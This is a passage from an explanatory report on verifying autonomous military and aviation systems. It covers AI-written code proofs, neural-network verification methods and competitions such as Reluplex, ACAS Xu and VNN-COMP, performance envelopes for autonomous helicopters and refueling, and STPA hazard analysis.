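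### Proofs written by AI

By late 2026, AI systems were writing most of the proof in some large projects. Kleppmann (2025) had argued in *Prediction* that proofs were an ideal task for language models because the proof assistant's kernel rejects any nonsense a model writes, and the model tries again. In the trial Galois described, Anthropic's model Claude could already complete many complex steps, but an expert had to manage the project.

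Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 22, 2026) describes a joint project with the formal methods company Theorem, in which Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. The team took the specifications from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to see whether any crash it. Claude had to prove that no input of the permitted size would cause a failure, which a fuzz test can't establish because it tries only some inputs. The kernel of the Rocq proof assistant checked the result.

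Claude's no-crash proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where a fuzz test feeds data into a library. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), each proof shows that the program exits normally on every input under 64 megabytes, without crashing, misusing memory or failing an assertion (a check that programmers have written into the code). The proofs apply only to single-threaded programs compiled for RISC-V processors, with a fixed amount of memory and a modeled version of Linux. They do not cover other ways of calling the libraries or rule out other bugs.

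Suppose a drone's ground station uses one of these libraries to read incoming messages. Under the stated conditions, the proof would show that a malformed message cannot crash the part of the library that the test exercises, but not necessarily that the library reads the coordinates in a message correctly.

The project was very productive within its scope. It produced 180 million lines of proofs, according to the headline of Smith (2026), *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, and took a few weeks. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian report on the project, puts a typical proof at about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. According to the same report, Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One was a memory error in libexpat, a widely used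 library for reading structured text.

A direct comparison with seL4 would make the new project look better than it is, because seL4's proof covers everything the kernel should do, while most of the new proofs show only that certain failures are absent. Even so, the project saves a great deal of human labor. Its proofs run to 33 lines per machine instruction, and one line of C usually becomes several instructions, so they are probably much longer than seL4's for the same amount of code, though this matters little if nobody has to read them.

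AI has also proved more demanding properties. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, November 10, 2026) reported that Google DeepMind's system had proved the main security properties of the software behind Signal, the encrypted messaging service. The proofs apply to the unmodified machine code and contain about 6.5 million lines. They rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor definitions that people have to trust. If those lines contain a mistake, the proof-checking kernel may accept a proof of the wrong property.

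This moves much of the human work from writing proofs to writing specifications. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, choosing the specification, model and assumptions becomes the bottleneck. Their employer sells verification services, which gives them an interest in this conclusion, but the drone example supports it. An AI system could prove in seconds that the second repair satisfies the commander's rule, and the drone could still fire on an old authorization. Researchers are also trying to automate the translation of requirements. Wang, Farrell and colleagues, in *Supporting Formal Software Verification with Large Language Models*, combined an earlier version of Claude with a conventional checker and tried it on nine systems from Lockheed Martin, the American defense company.

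### Where the proofs stop

The drone's software cannot directly detect whether the link is up. If it declares the link lost after two seconds of silence, then for those two seconds the program's variable still reads "up" while the link is down, and the software can enable release. The proof is correct, but it covers the variable, not the link itself. Engineers can shorten the delay or include it in the model, but they cannot remove it, because any receiver needs some time to distinguish a lost link from a pause in transmission.

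Sensors raise the same difficulty in a more serious form. The Liverpool proofs assume that the sensors are always accurate. A model checker can also explore what happens when a sensor fails, but somebody has to specify how it can fail. A neural network's detection errors are much harder to describe, and proofs about neural networks need their own methods.

Proofs also depend on hardware and supporting software that they do not cover. The original seL4 proof assumed that the processor, the compiler and some low-level code worked correctly. Symbolic Software (2026) describes a case where such an assumption failed, and a bug in a supporting layer made a formally verified cryptographic library give wrong results. The library's maker stressed that the fault lay in that layer. Symbolic Software, a critic of the company, calls this accurate but misleading, since users got corrupted results either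 way. Military certifiers therefore need any claim that a system is "formally verified" to come with a list of the parts that the proof leaves out.

The verification tools also need checking. DO-178C, the main standard for software in civil aircraft, has had a supplement on formal methods since 2011, so a proof can count as evidence. But Webster and colleagues acknowledge that their model checker would have to pass a rigorous examination before a regulator could accept its results.

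Scale still limits verification, but less than the number of states suggests, because researchers can merge states that make no difference to the property being checked. One team cited in the Liverpool study used such simplifications to check a program with more than 10¹³⁰⁰ states. Merging helps less when most of a program's variables affect one another. Engineers can also avoid the problem by verifying only a small part of the system, such as a monitor that overrides the rest.

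The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook lists formal verification among its test strategies, alongside adversarial testing and trials on substitute vehicles. Formal verification has a fairly minor role there, since the executive summary highlights about a dozen methods and practices but omits it. The guidebook warns that black-box software may behave in unknown ways in untested scenarios. Where engineers can read the code, a proof can cover those scenarios, but it cannot make up for faulty requirements, another difficulty the guidebook lists. The guidebook also recommends code isolation, which separates critical from noncritical software and so reduces how much software needs proof. DARPA's teams did this on Little Bird.

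## Proving properties of neural networks

A neural network that is no longer being trained is a fixed formula, so people can prove things about it even though it has no written rules to check. The network multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds the results, passes each sum through a simple function and repeats this over several layers. Engineers usually want to prove that every input in a given range produces an output in a specified range. A verifier, the program that attempts the proof, succeeds, finds an input that breaks the property, or fails to reach an answer in the time allowed. A proof covers only one set of weights, so a retrained network needs a new proof.

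### A network with two units

The simple function is often a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. It passes a positive number through unchanged and turns a negative number into zero:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

A unit is "on" when z is positive and "off" otherwise. Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, each between −1 and 1, and this output:

y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2)

Suppose a small drone's controller commands a turn rate of y degrees per second, and the engineers have to prove that y always stays below 3.

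The proof method that needs the least computation is interval arithmetic, which tracks only the smallest and largest value each quantity can take. Here x1 + x2 lies between −2 and 2, so the output of the first ReLU lies between 0 and 2. The second has the same range, so y is at most 4. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property. The first unit reaches 2 only when x2 is 1, and the second only when x2 is −1, so they cannot both reach 2 at once. Interval arithmetic misses this because it bounds each unit separately.

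The engineers can recover it by splitting the problem into cases:

| First unit | Second unit | Output | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2x1 | 2 |
| on | off | x1 + x2 | 2 |
| off | on | x1 − x2 | 2 |
| off | off | 0 | 0 |

Within each case the formula is linear, so its maximum is easy to find. The output never exceeds 2, which proves the property.

The number of cases can make verification difficult. A unit that stays on, or stays off, over the whole input range needs no splitting, but each undecided unit doubles the count, so n of them can require 2ⁿ cases. Ten undecided units give 1,024 cases, and 300 give about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network. Verifiers can still be fast on many of the networks people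 build.

### Combining bounds with splitting

Modern verifiers calculate a bound first and split only where the bound is too loose. In the example, a verifier might begin by splitting on the first unit. If that unit is off, y equals the second unit alone, which interval arithmetic already limits to 2, so the verifier doesn't need to split again. If the first unit is on, the bound is still 4, and the verifier has to split on the second unit too. That makes three cases instead of four. In a large network, one good bound early on can remove millions of cases.

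Better bounds help too. Instead of an interval, a verifier can place a straight line above each undecided ReLU. When z is between −2 and 2, ReLU(z) never rises above 1 + z/2. Using that line for both units gives:

y ≤ 1 + (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 + (x1 − x2)/2 = 2 + x1 ≤ 3

This time x2 cancels out, because the lines preserve how each unit depends on the inputs. The bound falls from 4 to 3 without any splitting. A bound of 3 still allows y to equal 3, so the verifier would have to split to prove that y stays *below* 3, but this calculation alone would have proved a limit of 3.5.

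The best tools still work this way, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The winner, α,β-CROWN, automatically adjusts the lines to tighten the bound and uses a graphics processor for speed. When a network is small, some tools split the input ranges instead of the units. This is practical with five inputs but impractical with the 150,000 or so numbers in a small color photograph.

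### Reluplex and ACAS Xu

Before 2017, specialized verifiers could handle networks with only about 10 to 20 hidden units. Katz and colleagues reached 300 with Reluplex, which extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving systems of linear inequalities. Reluplex lets a unit's input and output be temporarily inconsistent, then repairs them, and splits the problem into cases for a unit only after repairing it five times. Splitting on about a tenth of the units was often enough to settle the rest.

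"Reluplex: An Efficient SMT Solver for Verifying Deep Neural Networks" tests its method on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. An earlier version of the system looked up its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes. Because certified aircraft computers have limited memory, developers replaced the table with 45 neural networks totaling less than three megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its relative heading and the speeds of both aircraft. Each network scores five advisories (clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right), and the system issues the one with the lowest score. Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but it could still give a wrong advisory in a situation between those tested.

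Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, including these:

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set threshold | 45 | Proved for 41; no answer for 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
| In one type of encounter with an intruder directly ahead, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved | 8 hours |
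| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advisory is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| If vertical separation is large, the advisory is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | Timed out |
| If vertical separation is large and the last advisory was "weak left", the next is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample found | 11 hours |

The counterexample was an input for which the network's output differed from the original table's. Signs of this fault had already appeared in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

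Another property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advisory when the intruder was far away and slow. It failed on 35 of the 36 networks listed for it. The researchers later decided that the networks were behaving acceptably, because they strongly favored repeating the previous advisory, which might have been a turn. Experts had therefore specified a requirement they did not really want, even though the networks had only five inputs, all of which any pilot would understand.

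### What verifiers could prove in 2026

*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) counts more than a dozen verifiers, many of which compete each year in VNN-COMP. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner et al., *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). The 2026 competition had 13 tools.

ACAS Xu is now an easy test. The organizers turned the ten properties into 186 problems and allowed 116 seconds for each. Three tools solved all of them, including the one about strong turns that Reluplex had failed to solve, and the fastest tools solved most problems within a few seconds. The tools produced 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. Faster computers explain some of the improvement, but hardware alone probably doesn't explain a drop from hours or days to seconds.

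Results for other kinds of network vary widely. In the table, "robust" means that the answer survives small changes to every input, or to selected ones:

| Network | Size | Property | Best score by one tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts the remaining life of aircraft parts, from Collins Aerospace | 60,000–262,000 weights | Prediction is robust, moves in the right direction, or stays in an expected range | 45 proofs and 17 counterexamples in 62 problems |
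| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million weights | Label is robust | 18 proofs in 18 problems |
| Simplified YOLO, an object detector | Images of 52 × 52 pixels | At least one box still marks the object | 66 proofs in 72 problems |
| Traffic-sign classifiers with weights of mostly +1 or −1 | 0.9–1.8 million weights | Label is robust | No proofs and 36 counterexamples in 45 problems |

The number of weights is therefore a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Some of the VGG-16 problems allow only one pixel to change, which leaves few units undecided. The best of the three traffic-sign classifiers correctly identified 96 percent of German test images, but no tool could prove any of them robust around even one image. In most of those problems no proof was possible, because a small change to the image did alter the network's answer.

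Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate, and the loss may be greater when the proofs must cover larger changes to the input. Ladner and colleagues give figures for classifiers that sort small photographs into ten categories. One network, trained to withstand changes of 2 brightness steps out of 255, labels 84 percent of photographs correctly, and a verifier can prove robustness for 66 percent. For the same design trained to withstand 8 steps, the figures are 57 and 35 percent.

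Verifiers also make mistakes. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. In the main group of problems, the winner gave one wrong answer and the fourth-placed tool, NeuralSAT, gave 94. These counts include invalid or missing counterexamples, which waste an engineer's time but do not certify an unsafe network. A false proof could certify one, and it is harder to detect because nobody knows the right answer to most of the problems. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 problems about vision transformers, a type of image network, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. The people who set those problems had removed nearly all those with counterexamples, so a program that always answered "proved" would have scored close to full marks. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other problems, so its 200 proofs need independent confirmation.

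The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, was largely the work of Claude Code, an AI coding agent that two researchers directed for two months. It solved 3,108 of the 3,373 main problems, against 3,164 for the winner, and made no recorded errors. A certifier may still hesitate to rely on a verifier that no person wrote line by line. The natural solution is for the verifier to output a proof that a small, separate program can check, as proof assistants do for conventional software. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues built such a checker for the verifier Marabou, and the competition's organizers hope eventually to require checkable proofs from all entrants.

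Rounding is another weak point. Many verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, while an aircraft's computer rounds after every operation. If two advisories have almost equal scores, rounding could change which one the system chooses. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic, and Katz and colleagues acknowledged that their safeguards did not guarantee correct results. Before 2026, the competition tolerated enough rounding error that a proof and a counterexample for the same problem could both count as correct. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) provides 912 pieces of C code whose correct verdicts are already known, so developers can test whether a verifier is right about the code and not just the idealized formula.

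### A network in control of a moving vehicle

The ACAS Xu proofs cover only the advisories, and Katz and colleagues left it to later work to show that an aircraft following them avoids a collision. Showing this requires closed-loop reachability analysis, which examines the network together with the motion of the vehicle it controls.

The verifier starts with every state the vehicle might be in, such as a range of positions and speeds. It bounds the commands the network could give in those states, then bounds the states the vehicle could be in one control step later, and repeats from there. If none of these bounds overlaps a forbidden region, the vehicle cannot enter that region during the period analyzed, provided that the equations of motion are accurate.

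Each bound is slightly too wide, and the excess carries over into the next step. Suppose a truck is up to 1 meter to either side of the center of its lane, and at every step the controller removes half of the offset. After ten steps the truck is within a millimeter of the center. But interval arithmetic treats the offset and the correction as unrelated, so it adds a correction of up to 0.5 meters in either direction to an offset of up to 1 meter and gets 1.5 meters. The range grows by half at every step, and after ten steps the bound is 58 meters to either side, which is valid but useless. Better tools keep track of how the correction depends on the offset, which slows the growth but doesn't always stop it.

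Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe how four such tools performed on 12 problems. The controllers had at most a thousand units and 12 inputs, so they were tiny beside VGG-16. All four tools proved that a car keeps a safe distance for five seconds after the car ahead brakes, and none took more than about three seconds. (One of them assumed that the controller reacts continuously, not every tenth of a second.)

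A harder problem was to prove that a quadrotor settles at a height of about 1 meter when it starts up to 0.4 meters from a reference point in each direction, moving at up to 0.4 meters per second along each axis. The tool CORA proved this in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach needed 58 minutes, after splitting the starting region into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach succeeded only when the starting ranges were a hundredth as wide. No tool could prove that a docking spacecraft stays within its speed limit for 40 seconds, although it appeared to do so in simulated runs.

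One aviation problem in the set is VerticalCAS, a relative of ACAS Xu that tells a pilot once a second whether to climb or descend. An aircraft about 130 feet above an intruder is already descending, and it must keep more than 100 feet of vertical separation for ten seconds. The tools can prove that it maintains this separation if it starts by descending at 19.5 feet per second, but they found violations at 25.5 and 28.5. At 22.5, the aircraft maintains the separation if the pilot always chooses the middle of the permitted accelerations, but not if the pilot always chooses the one that brings the two aircraft closer. The networks are the same in both cases, so a certifier would have to know which pilot behavior the proof assumes. A violation does not mean a collision, because the rule considers only altitude and the aircraft are still at least 15 seconds from meeting horizontally.

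Verification tools are improving more slowly than before. *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (2024) reported that tools ran up to ten times faster than the year before. In 2026 the tools solved essentially the same problems as in 2025, though JuliaReach solved several faster. Changing how networks are trained may help more than improving the tools. CORA took 412 seconds to verify a standard controller that steers a robot around an obstacle, but only 2 seconds to verify one trained on whole ranges of states instead of single points.

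Engineers can sometimes avoid following the vehicle through time. If every state in a region leads to another state in the same region one step later, the vehicle can never leave it. This is the same induction that proved the drone's radio-link rule, and errors cannot accumulate because the proof bounds only one step. In VNN-COMP 2026, three tools settled all 12 problems of this kind, on systems with two to six state variables, producing six proofs and six counterexamples. For a vehicle with more variables, finding a suitable region may be the hardest part.

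### The missing specification for images

The properties proved so far mostly concern inputs with a physical meaning. A pilot can say what "near and approaching from the left" means in meters and degrees, and can judge which advisory should follow. An image classifier like VGG-16 receives 150,528 brightness values. VNN-LIB, the language engineers use to write properties for most verifiers, can express ranges and inequalities over those values, but nobody knows which inequalities describe a tank, which is largely why engineers train networks to recognize one.

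Researchers therefore prove something else, called local robustness. They take an image x that a person has already labeled and choose a small number ε. The network is robust at x if it gives the same label to every image x′ in which no value differs from x by more than ε:

if |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every i, then label(x′) = label(x)

This is precise enough to prove and useful against slight sensor noise. It is a long way from "recognizes tanks".

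A proof that allows each pixel's brightness to change by up to 2 steps would not cover several changes to an image of a dark tank, with a brightness of 40, on sand with a brightness of 200. Fog that raises the tank's brightness to 100 changes those pixels by 60 steps, 30 times the limit. Moving the camera sideways by one pixel changes pixels along the tank's edge by 160 steps, although a person would hardly notice. Camouflage netting also changes part of the image by much more than the limit.

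Increasing ε does not solve the problem. If a distant tank is only 5 steps darker than the ground, a change of 5 steps can erase it. A network that still classified the image as a tank would satisfy the property and be wrong. The right tolerance differs between images and between parts of one image, so a single number cannot express it.

Adversaries make the problem worse because they need not keep their changes to an image within ε. A soldier can paint a pattern on a vehicle that changes a few hundred pixels by as much as the paint allows. An inflatable decoy requires no pixel-level manipulation. It looks like a tank in the image, so the network labels it as people would, but there is no tank on the ground.

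Robustness also doesn't show whether a network will correctly classify images that nobody has labeled, which include everything the system will see in the field. A network that classified every image as "truck" would be perfectly robust. Proofs of robustness therefore have to come with evidence of accuracy, which comes from tests.

### Proofs about more realistic changes

One reply is to specify physical changes. In VNN-COMP's MetaRoom problems, the camera moves and the verifier has to prove that the network still recognizes an indoor object. The best tools proved this in 93 of 100 problems. But the movements are tiny, such as 0.01 millimeters or 0.00025 degrees. A drone that drifts by a centimeter has moved a thousand times as far. The method also gives each pixel its own range of values over the whole movement and allows every combination of values within those ranges. Some combinations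 match no camera position, so a counterexample may be an image that the camera could never take.

A more ambitious reply is to train a second network to generate images from a few meaningful quantities, such as the distance to a vehicle, and some numbers that control the rest of the scene. Engineers connect it to the perception network and verify the two as one. The inputs then have a physical meaning again, and there are few enough of them to split. Ladner and colleagues describe one such system with five inputs, in which the generator draws a vehicle at a chosen distance and the perception network estimates that distance. The best tools found 8 proofs and 12 counterexamples in 21 problems. Another system steers a taxiing aircraft by camera. Its inputs are the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. Nine tools settled all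 60 problems about it, with 59 proofs and one counterexample.

This restores a usable specification, but the proof covers only images the generator can produce. If its training photographs contained no snow, the proof probably does not extend to snow. A counterexample may also come from an error in the generator, such as a vehicle drawn at the wrong distance, rather than a fault in the network being verified. Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* that the gap between model and reality limits every formal guarantee. That gap is especially hard to measure for a learned model of images, because measuring it fully would require a specification of realistic images.

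Other researchers settle for a statistical guarantee. Suppose engineers photograph 999 vehicles at known positions, record the network's position errors and rank them from smallest to largest. The 990th is 6 meters. If the next photograph comes from the same conditions, its error is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so it has at least a 99 percent chance of being 6 meters or less. This method, called conformal prediction, works for a network of any size because it doesn't analyze the network's internal workings. Two verifiers from Vanderbilt University, NNV and n2v, use a form of it on networks too large for their exact methods.

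The 99 percent guarantee is weakest in the situations that worry a military certifier most, which are rare cases and changed conditions. The figure is an average over all the photographs, so if one in every hundred shows a rare type of vehicle, the network could misjudge that type every time and still meet the guarantee. The guarantee also does not hold once conditions change, and an enemy who has studied the network will try to change them.

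Engineers can also leave the perception network out of the proof and assume a limit on its errors. For the delivery aircraft that has to stay 50 meters from people, they could design the controller to keep an estimated distance of at least 56 meters, then prove that it is safe as long as each position estimate is within 6 meters of the truth. Tests would then have to support the 6-meter limit. At ten images a second, even a 1 percent failure rate would mean about six bad estimates a minute, so the aircraft would need to combine several images before acting. It would also need a way to detect unfamiliar inputs, and the engineers would have to state the weather, terrain and lighting in which their tests support the limit.

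## Defining the conditions and behavior a system is cleared for

A performance envelope is the set of conditions in which a system's tests and proofs hold, together with limits on what the system may do in them. Engineers leave a margin for error, which can be large for experimental software. In *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network*, Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022) worked out safety requirements for a hypothetical flight test in which a neural network flies a wingman aircraft, either a modified F-16 or a Learjet. On both aircraft, experiments are limited to a small part of what the airframe can do, which leaves a safety pilot room to recover.

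### Limits on conditions and limits on behavior

Some limits concern the world around the system, such as weather, light, terrain and enemy activity. Others concern the system's own behavior, such as its position, its speed and the actions it may take. The delivery aircraft that has to stay 50 meters from people might have this envelope:

| Conditions | Behavior |
|---|---|
| Sensors can detect a person at 74 meters or more | Fly no faster than 12 meters per second |
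| Open fields, no streets | Fly no higher than 40 meters |
| No jamming of satellite navigation | Stay at least 50 meters from every detected person |

Suppose fog cuts the detection range to 60 meters. The aircraft can still obey its speed and height limits, and its behavior looks normal until it meets someone. But when it detects a person at 60 meters, it needs 24 meters to stop and ends up 36 meters away. Conversely, an aircraft that climbs to 80 meters on a clear day breaks a behavior limit in permitted conditions.

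An aircraft that is too high can descend, but an aircraft in fog can't remove the fog. It has to leave, land or fly under tighter limits, such as a lower speed. A speed limit that depends on visibility makes the aircraft more useful, but the aircraft then has to measure visibility correctly.

Behavior limits can also depend on one another. Hobbs and colleagues describe a wingman that is still at a permitted distance from the lead aircraft but closing too fast to avoid a collision. If the minimum separation is 500 feet, a wingman 600 feet away has 100 feet in which to stop closing. If it is closing at 50 feet per second and can slow by 10 feet per second every second, it needs 125 feet, so a limit on distance alone would not catch the problem in time.

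### A pilot's checklist as an envelope

In their 2020 study, Costello and Xu drew an envelope for landing a helicopter at an unprepared site, a task that naval pilots perform largely by judgment. They interviewed senior officers who qualify pilots and followed several junior pilots through the process. Navy pilots use a checklist called SWEEP, which stands for size and slope, wind, elevation, escape route and power. Costello and Xu turned it into eight yes-or-no assessments, with these limits for the H-60 helicopter:

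| Assessment | Limit |
|---|---|
| Size | A circle 75 feet across |
| Slope | At most 5 degrees forward or aft and 2 degrees to either side |
| Obstructions | None in the circle that would hinder a safe landing |
| Wind | Headwind of 2 to 20 knots, crosswind below 5 knots |
| Power | A 10 percent margin throughout the approach |
| Elevation | Below 3,000 feet |
| Way in | A valid route to a hover above the site |
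| Escape route | A valid route back to the starting point |

Eight such answers have 256 possible combinations, and the aircraft may land only if all eight are "yes". It keeps checking until touchdown. If an answer changes, it abandons the landing, flies the escape route back to its starting point and looks for another site. When it has only enough fuel left to get home, it returns to base.

Inside the envelope, the aircraft's behavior may be non-deterministic, meaning that nobody can predict its exact choice from the inputs. Outside the envelope, it has to revert to deterministic behavior, which the certifying officials can predict. Costello and Xu give the example of an empty football field at sea level in calm wind. The aircraft could land anywhere between the 15-yard lines, clear of the goalposts, and the officials would not need to know where. Read literally, though, the wind limit could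 forbid this landing, which Costello and Xu meant to allow, because calm air may not supply 2 knots of headwind.

Costello and Xu wrote the requirements in PVS, a theorem prover, and used it to check their logic. They then tested the resulting model on 11 imaginary sites. It accepted the one site without faults and rejected the other ten, which had one fault each. They say that this does not formally verify any software. The model treats statements such as "the site is clear of obstructions" as either true or false, and something else has to decide whether a bush counts as an obstruction. Four naval commanders with the authority to qualify pilots agreed that the procedure was adequate, provided that its assumptions were valid. Costello and Xu acknowledge that much of the pilot's judgment is now in those assumptions.

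The eight assessments also cannot correct one another's errors. Suppose each gives a wrong answer once in 100 times, independently of the others. The aircraft would reject about 8 percent of good sites, which is only a nuisance. But if a site's only fault is a hidden ditch, the aircraft would land there once in 100 attempts, however accurate the other seven assessments were.

### Inside the envelope but unsuitable

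Flight tests showed how much those assumptions matter. *Autonomous Flight-Test Data in Support of Safety of Flight Certification*, by Costello, Jewell and Xu, analyzed 21 flights of the experimental UH-1 helicopter from Costello's study. The helicopter's software assessed size, slope, obstructions, wind and escape routes, but did not implement the 2020 procedure.

The test team arranged the obstacles on six flights in Virginia. The helicopter made 33 autonomous landings and met every requirement in the developer's contract. When someone drove a golf cart onto the landing site, the helicopter broke off its approach and flew its escape route.

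The other 15 flights supported Marines training in the California desert, where the helicopter had to deal with whatever obstacles were already there. It made 46 autonomous landings, including one in which dust from its rotor completely hid the ground. On one flight, Marines marked the landing spot with sandbags, but the software classified them as obstructions and chose another spot. The software treated anything 11 inches tall as an obstacle and kept well clear of it. Many of these objects were small shrubs or tumbleweeds, which a pilot would expect the rotor's downwash to blow away. When Marines needed water at a site with a lot of foliage, the safety pilot had to land manually.

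Costello and colleagues report that the helicopter stayed inside its envelope and that none of its landing decisions would have been unsafe. They still judged it unsuitable for the mission, and the senior officers they consulted all agreed. The helicopter also stopped searching once it found an acceptable site, even if that site was close to a road or people and a better one was nearby.

Simply relaxing the limits would not solve the problem, because a higher obstacle limit would admit rocks as well as tumbleweeds of the same height. To tell them apart, the helicopter would need a classifier, probably a neural network, and certifiers would need evidence that the classifier works.

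### Refueling behind a tanker

Costello and Xu's 2023 study applies the same idea to refueling in flight. The Navy's tankers trail a hose that ends in a basket called a drogue. The receiving aircraft has to push its fuel probe into a coupler in the middle of the drogue, with less than 4 inches of error. Costello and Xu propose two envelopes, one inside the other.

The outer one, the "corridor of autonomy", is a cylinder 10 feet across and 20 feet long behind the tanker, centered on where the drogue should be. The vision software may identify an object as the drogue only if the object is inside this cylinder. This rules out objects such as the tanker's round exhaust nozzles, but the software could still make a false detection inside the cylinder.

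The inner cone, called the "cone of happiness", narrows toward the coupler, and the tip of the probe has to stay inside it. If the tip leaves the cone, the aircraft slows and returns to a waiting point 5 to 20 feet behind the drogue. Costello and Xu leave the cone's dimensions to flight tests. Suppose its radius is 24 inches at 10 feet from the coupler and shrinks evenly to 4 inches at the coupler. A probe 10 inches off center would be inside the cone at 5 feet, where the radius is 14 inches, but outside it at 2 feet, where the radius is 8 inches.

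Costello and Xu assume that satellite navigation can locate the receiving aircraft relative to the tanker to within 4 inches. That error alone could use up the whole tolerance at contact, and turbulence also moves the drogue, so the aircraft needs a camera for the last few feet.

The 2023 study contains no flight-test data. Uncrewed or automated aircraft had already refueled this way in 2006 and 2015, but under temporary clearances and human supervision. The proposal's aim is a permanent clearance without a supervisor. Costello and Xu list emergencies, hardware malfunctions, sensor limitations and cyber intrusion among the cases that still need study.

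*A Framework for Airworthiness Certification of Autonomous Systems* (Costello and Adams, 2023) describes a two-day summit on naval airworthiness in June 2021 that also used refueling as its example. The Navy, Air Force, Army, NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration took part, along with four aircraft manufacturers and three universities. The participants agreed to limit the neural network to locating the drogue. Conventional software flies the aircraft to the waiting point and enforces a keep-out zone around the tanker throughout. A separate monitor can override the network's output, as the next section explains. Engineers can certify the monitor by existing methods because its behavior is deterministic.

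This agreement covered a strategy and did not approve an aircraft. Costello and Adams recommend that a Pentagon working group write the missing criteria and standards for learned components, including rules for choosing and managing training data.

### Finding the limits nobody wrote down

An envelope protects only against dangers that somebody has thought of. One way to find others is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Traditional hazard analysis concentrates on components that fail. STPA also looks for commands that would be dangerous in a particular situation even if every component worked. It has four steps:

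1. List the losses to prevent, such as a death or a destroyed aircraft, and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, and what feedback each controller receives.
3. For each command, ask whether it would be dangerous to give it, to withhold it, to give it at the wrong time, or to apply it for too long or too short a time.
4. Work out why a person or program might do this.

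McCafferty and Bumgardner, in *An Assessment of STPA as Applied to the Scaled Flight Demonstrator*, used the method on a remotely piloted model of an airliner. They examined 33 commands and found 73 ways they could be unsafe. For example, the pilot might retract the flaps while flying too slowly because the display shows the wrong airspeed or does not mark the stall speed. Drawing the diagram also exposed several false assumptions within the team about how the aircraft worked. But the method takes time to learn, and it was not good at identifying specific hardware or software failures.

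John Thomas of MIT illustrates the method with an autonomous aircraft preparing to land. Its software estimates the crosswind at the landing site from the aircraft's sideslip at altitude and aborts the landing because the estimate is too high, although the aircraft has too little fuel for another attempt. The remote operator could order it to land but doesn't, expecting it to land anyway because a report says the wind on the ground is acceptable. No part has failed and the crosswind limit was applied correctly, but the envelope lacked a rule for when low fuel should take priority.

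Thomas and the Air Force engineer Ryan Bowers applied STPA to the XQ-58A, a large uncrewed aircraft that neural networks first flew in July 2023. *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* (Bowers and Thomas, 2024) describes the aircraft's protections. Developers had trained the networks in simulation to stay within limits. The aircraft clipped any command above a maximum or below a minimum, and it disconnected the network if speed or altitude went out of bounds. A remote pilot could also disconnect it at any time. According to MIT AeroAstro's *"Safety implications of autonomous vehicles" wins Best Paper at 2023 Symposium*, the analysis came after the usual airworthiness and safety assessments but before the flight tests. Bowers and Thomas treated the network as a black box that could do anything at any time, and asked whether the protections would be enough.

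They found several gaps. The aircraft limited each command separately, so it could not prevent dangerous combinations. An airframe may tolerate a hard pull-up or a fast roll but not both together. Suppose it is safe only when the two commands, each as a percentage of its own limit, add up to no more than 150. Then one-eighth of the combinations that pass both limits would be unsafe. The limiter also kept no record of earlier commands, so a network could roll the aircraft left and right in growing swings while keeping every command within the limits.

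The speed and altitude bounds were hard to lower for a trial, so testers could not check the automatic disconnection without flying up to the real limits. The remote pilot's display was also misleading, because "autonomy mode" could be on while the network was not in control. MIT AeroAstro reports that confusion over who was flying could have been catastrophic.

Even a protective maneuver created new risks. Before handing control back to the pilot, the aircraft leveled its wings and nose and steadied its speed. This is usually safe, but it might not be if, for instance, the aircraft was turning to avoid the crewed plane accompanying it.

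Because the design was already fixed, the team had to cover some of these gaps with test procedures, which Bowers and Thomas call heavy-handed. They recommend doing the analysis during design, as Hobbs and colleagues did for their wingman before anyone had built it.

### Recognizing unfamiliar inputs

A system can compare its speed with a limit, but no instrument directly measures whether a camera image resembles the images in a network's training data. Engineers have developed several ways to detect out-of-distribution inputs:

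| Method | Warning sign | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Check the network's confidence | Low confidence in every label | Networks can be very confident about objects they have never seen |
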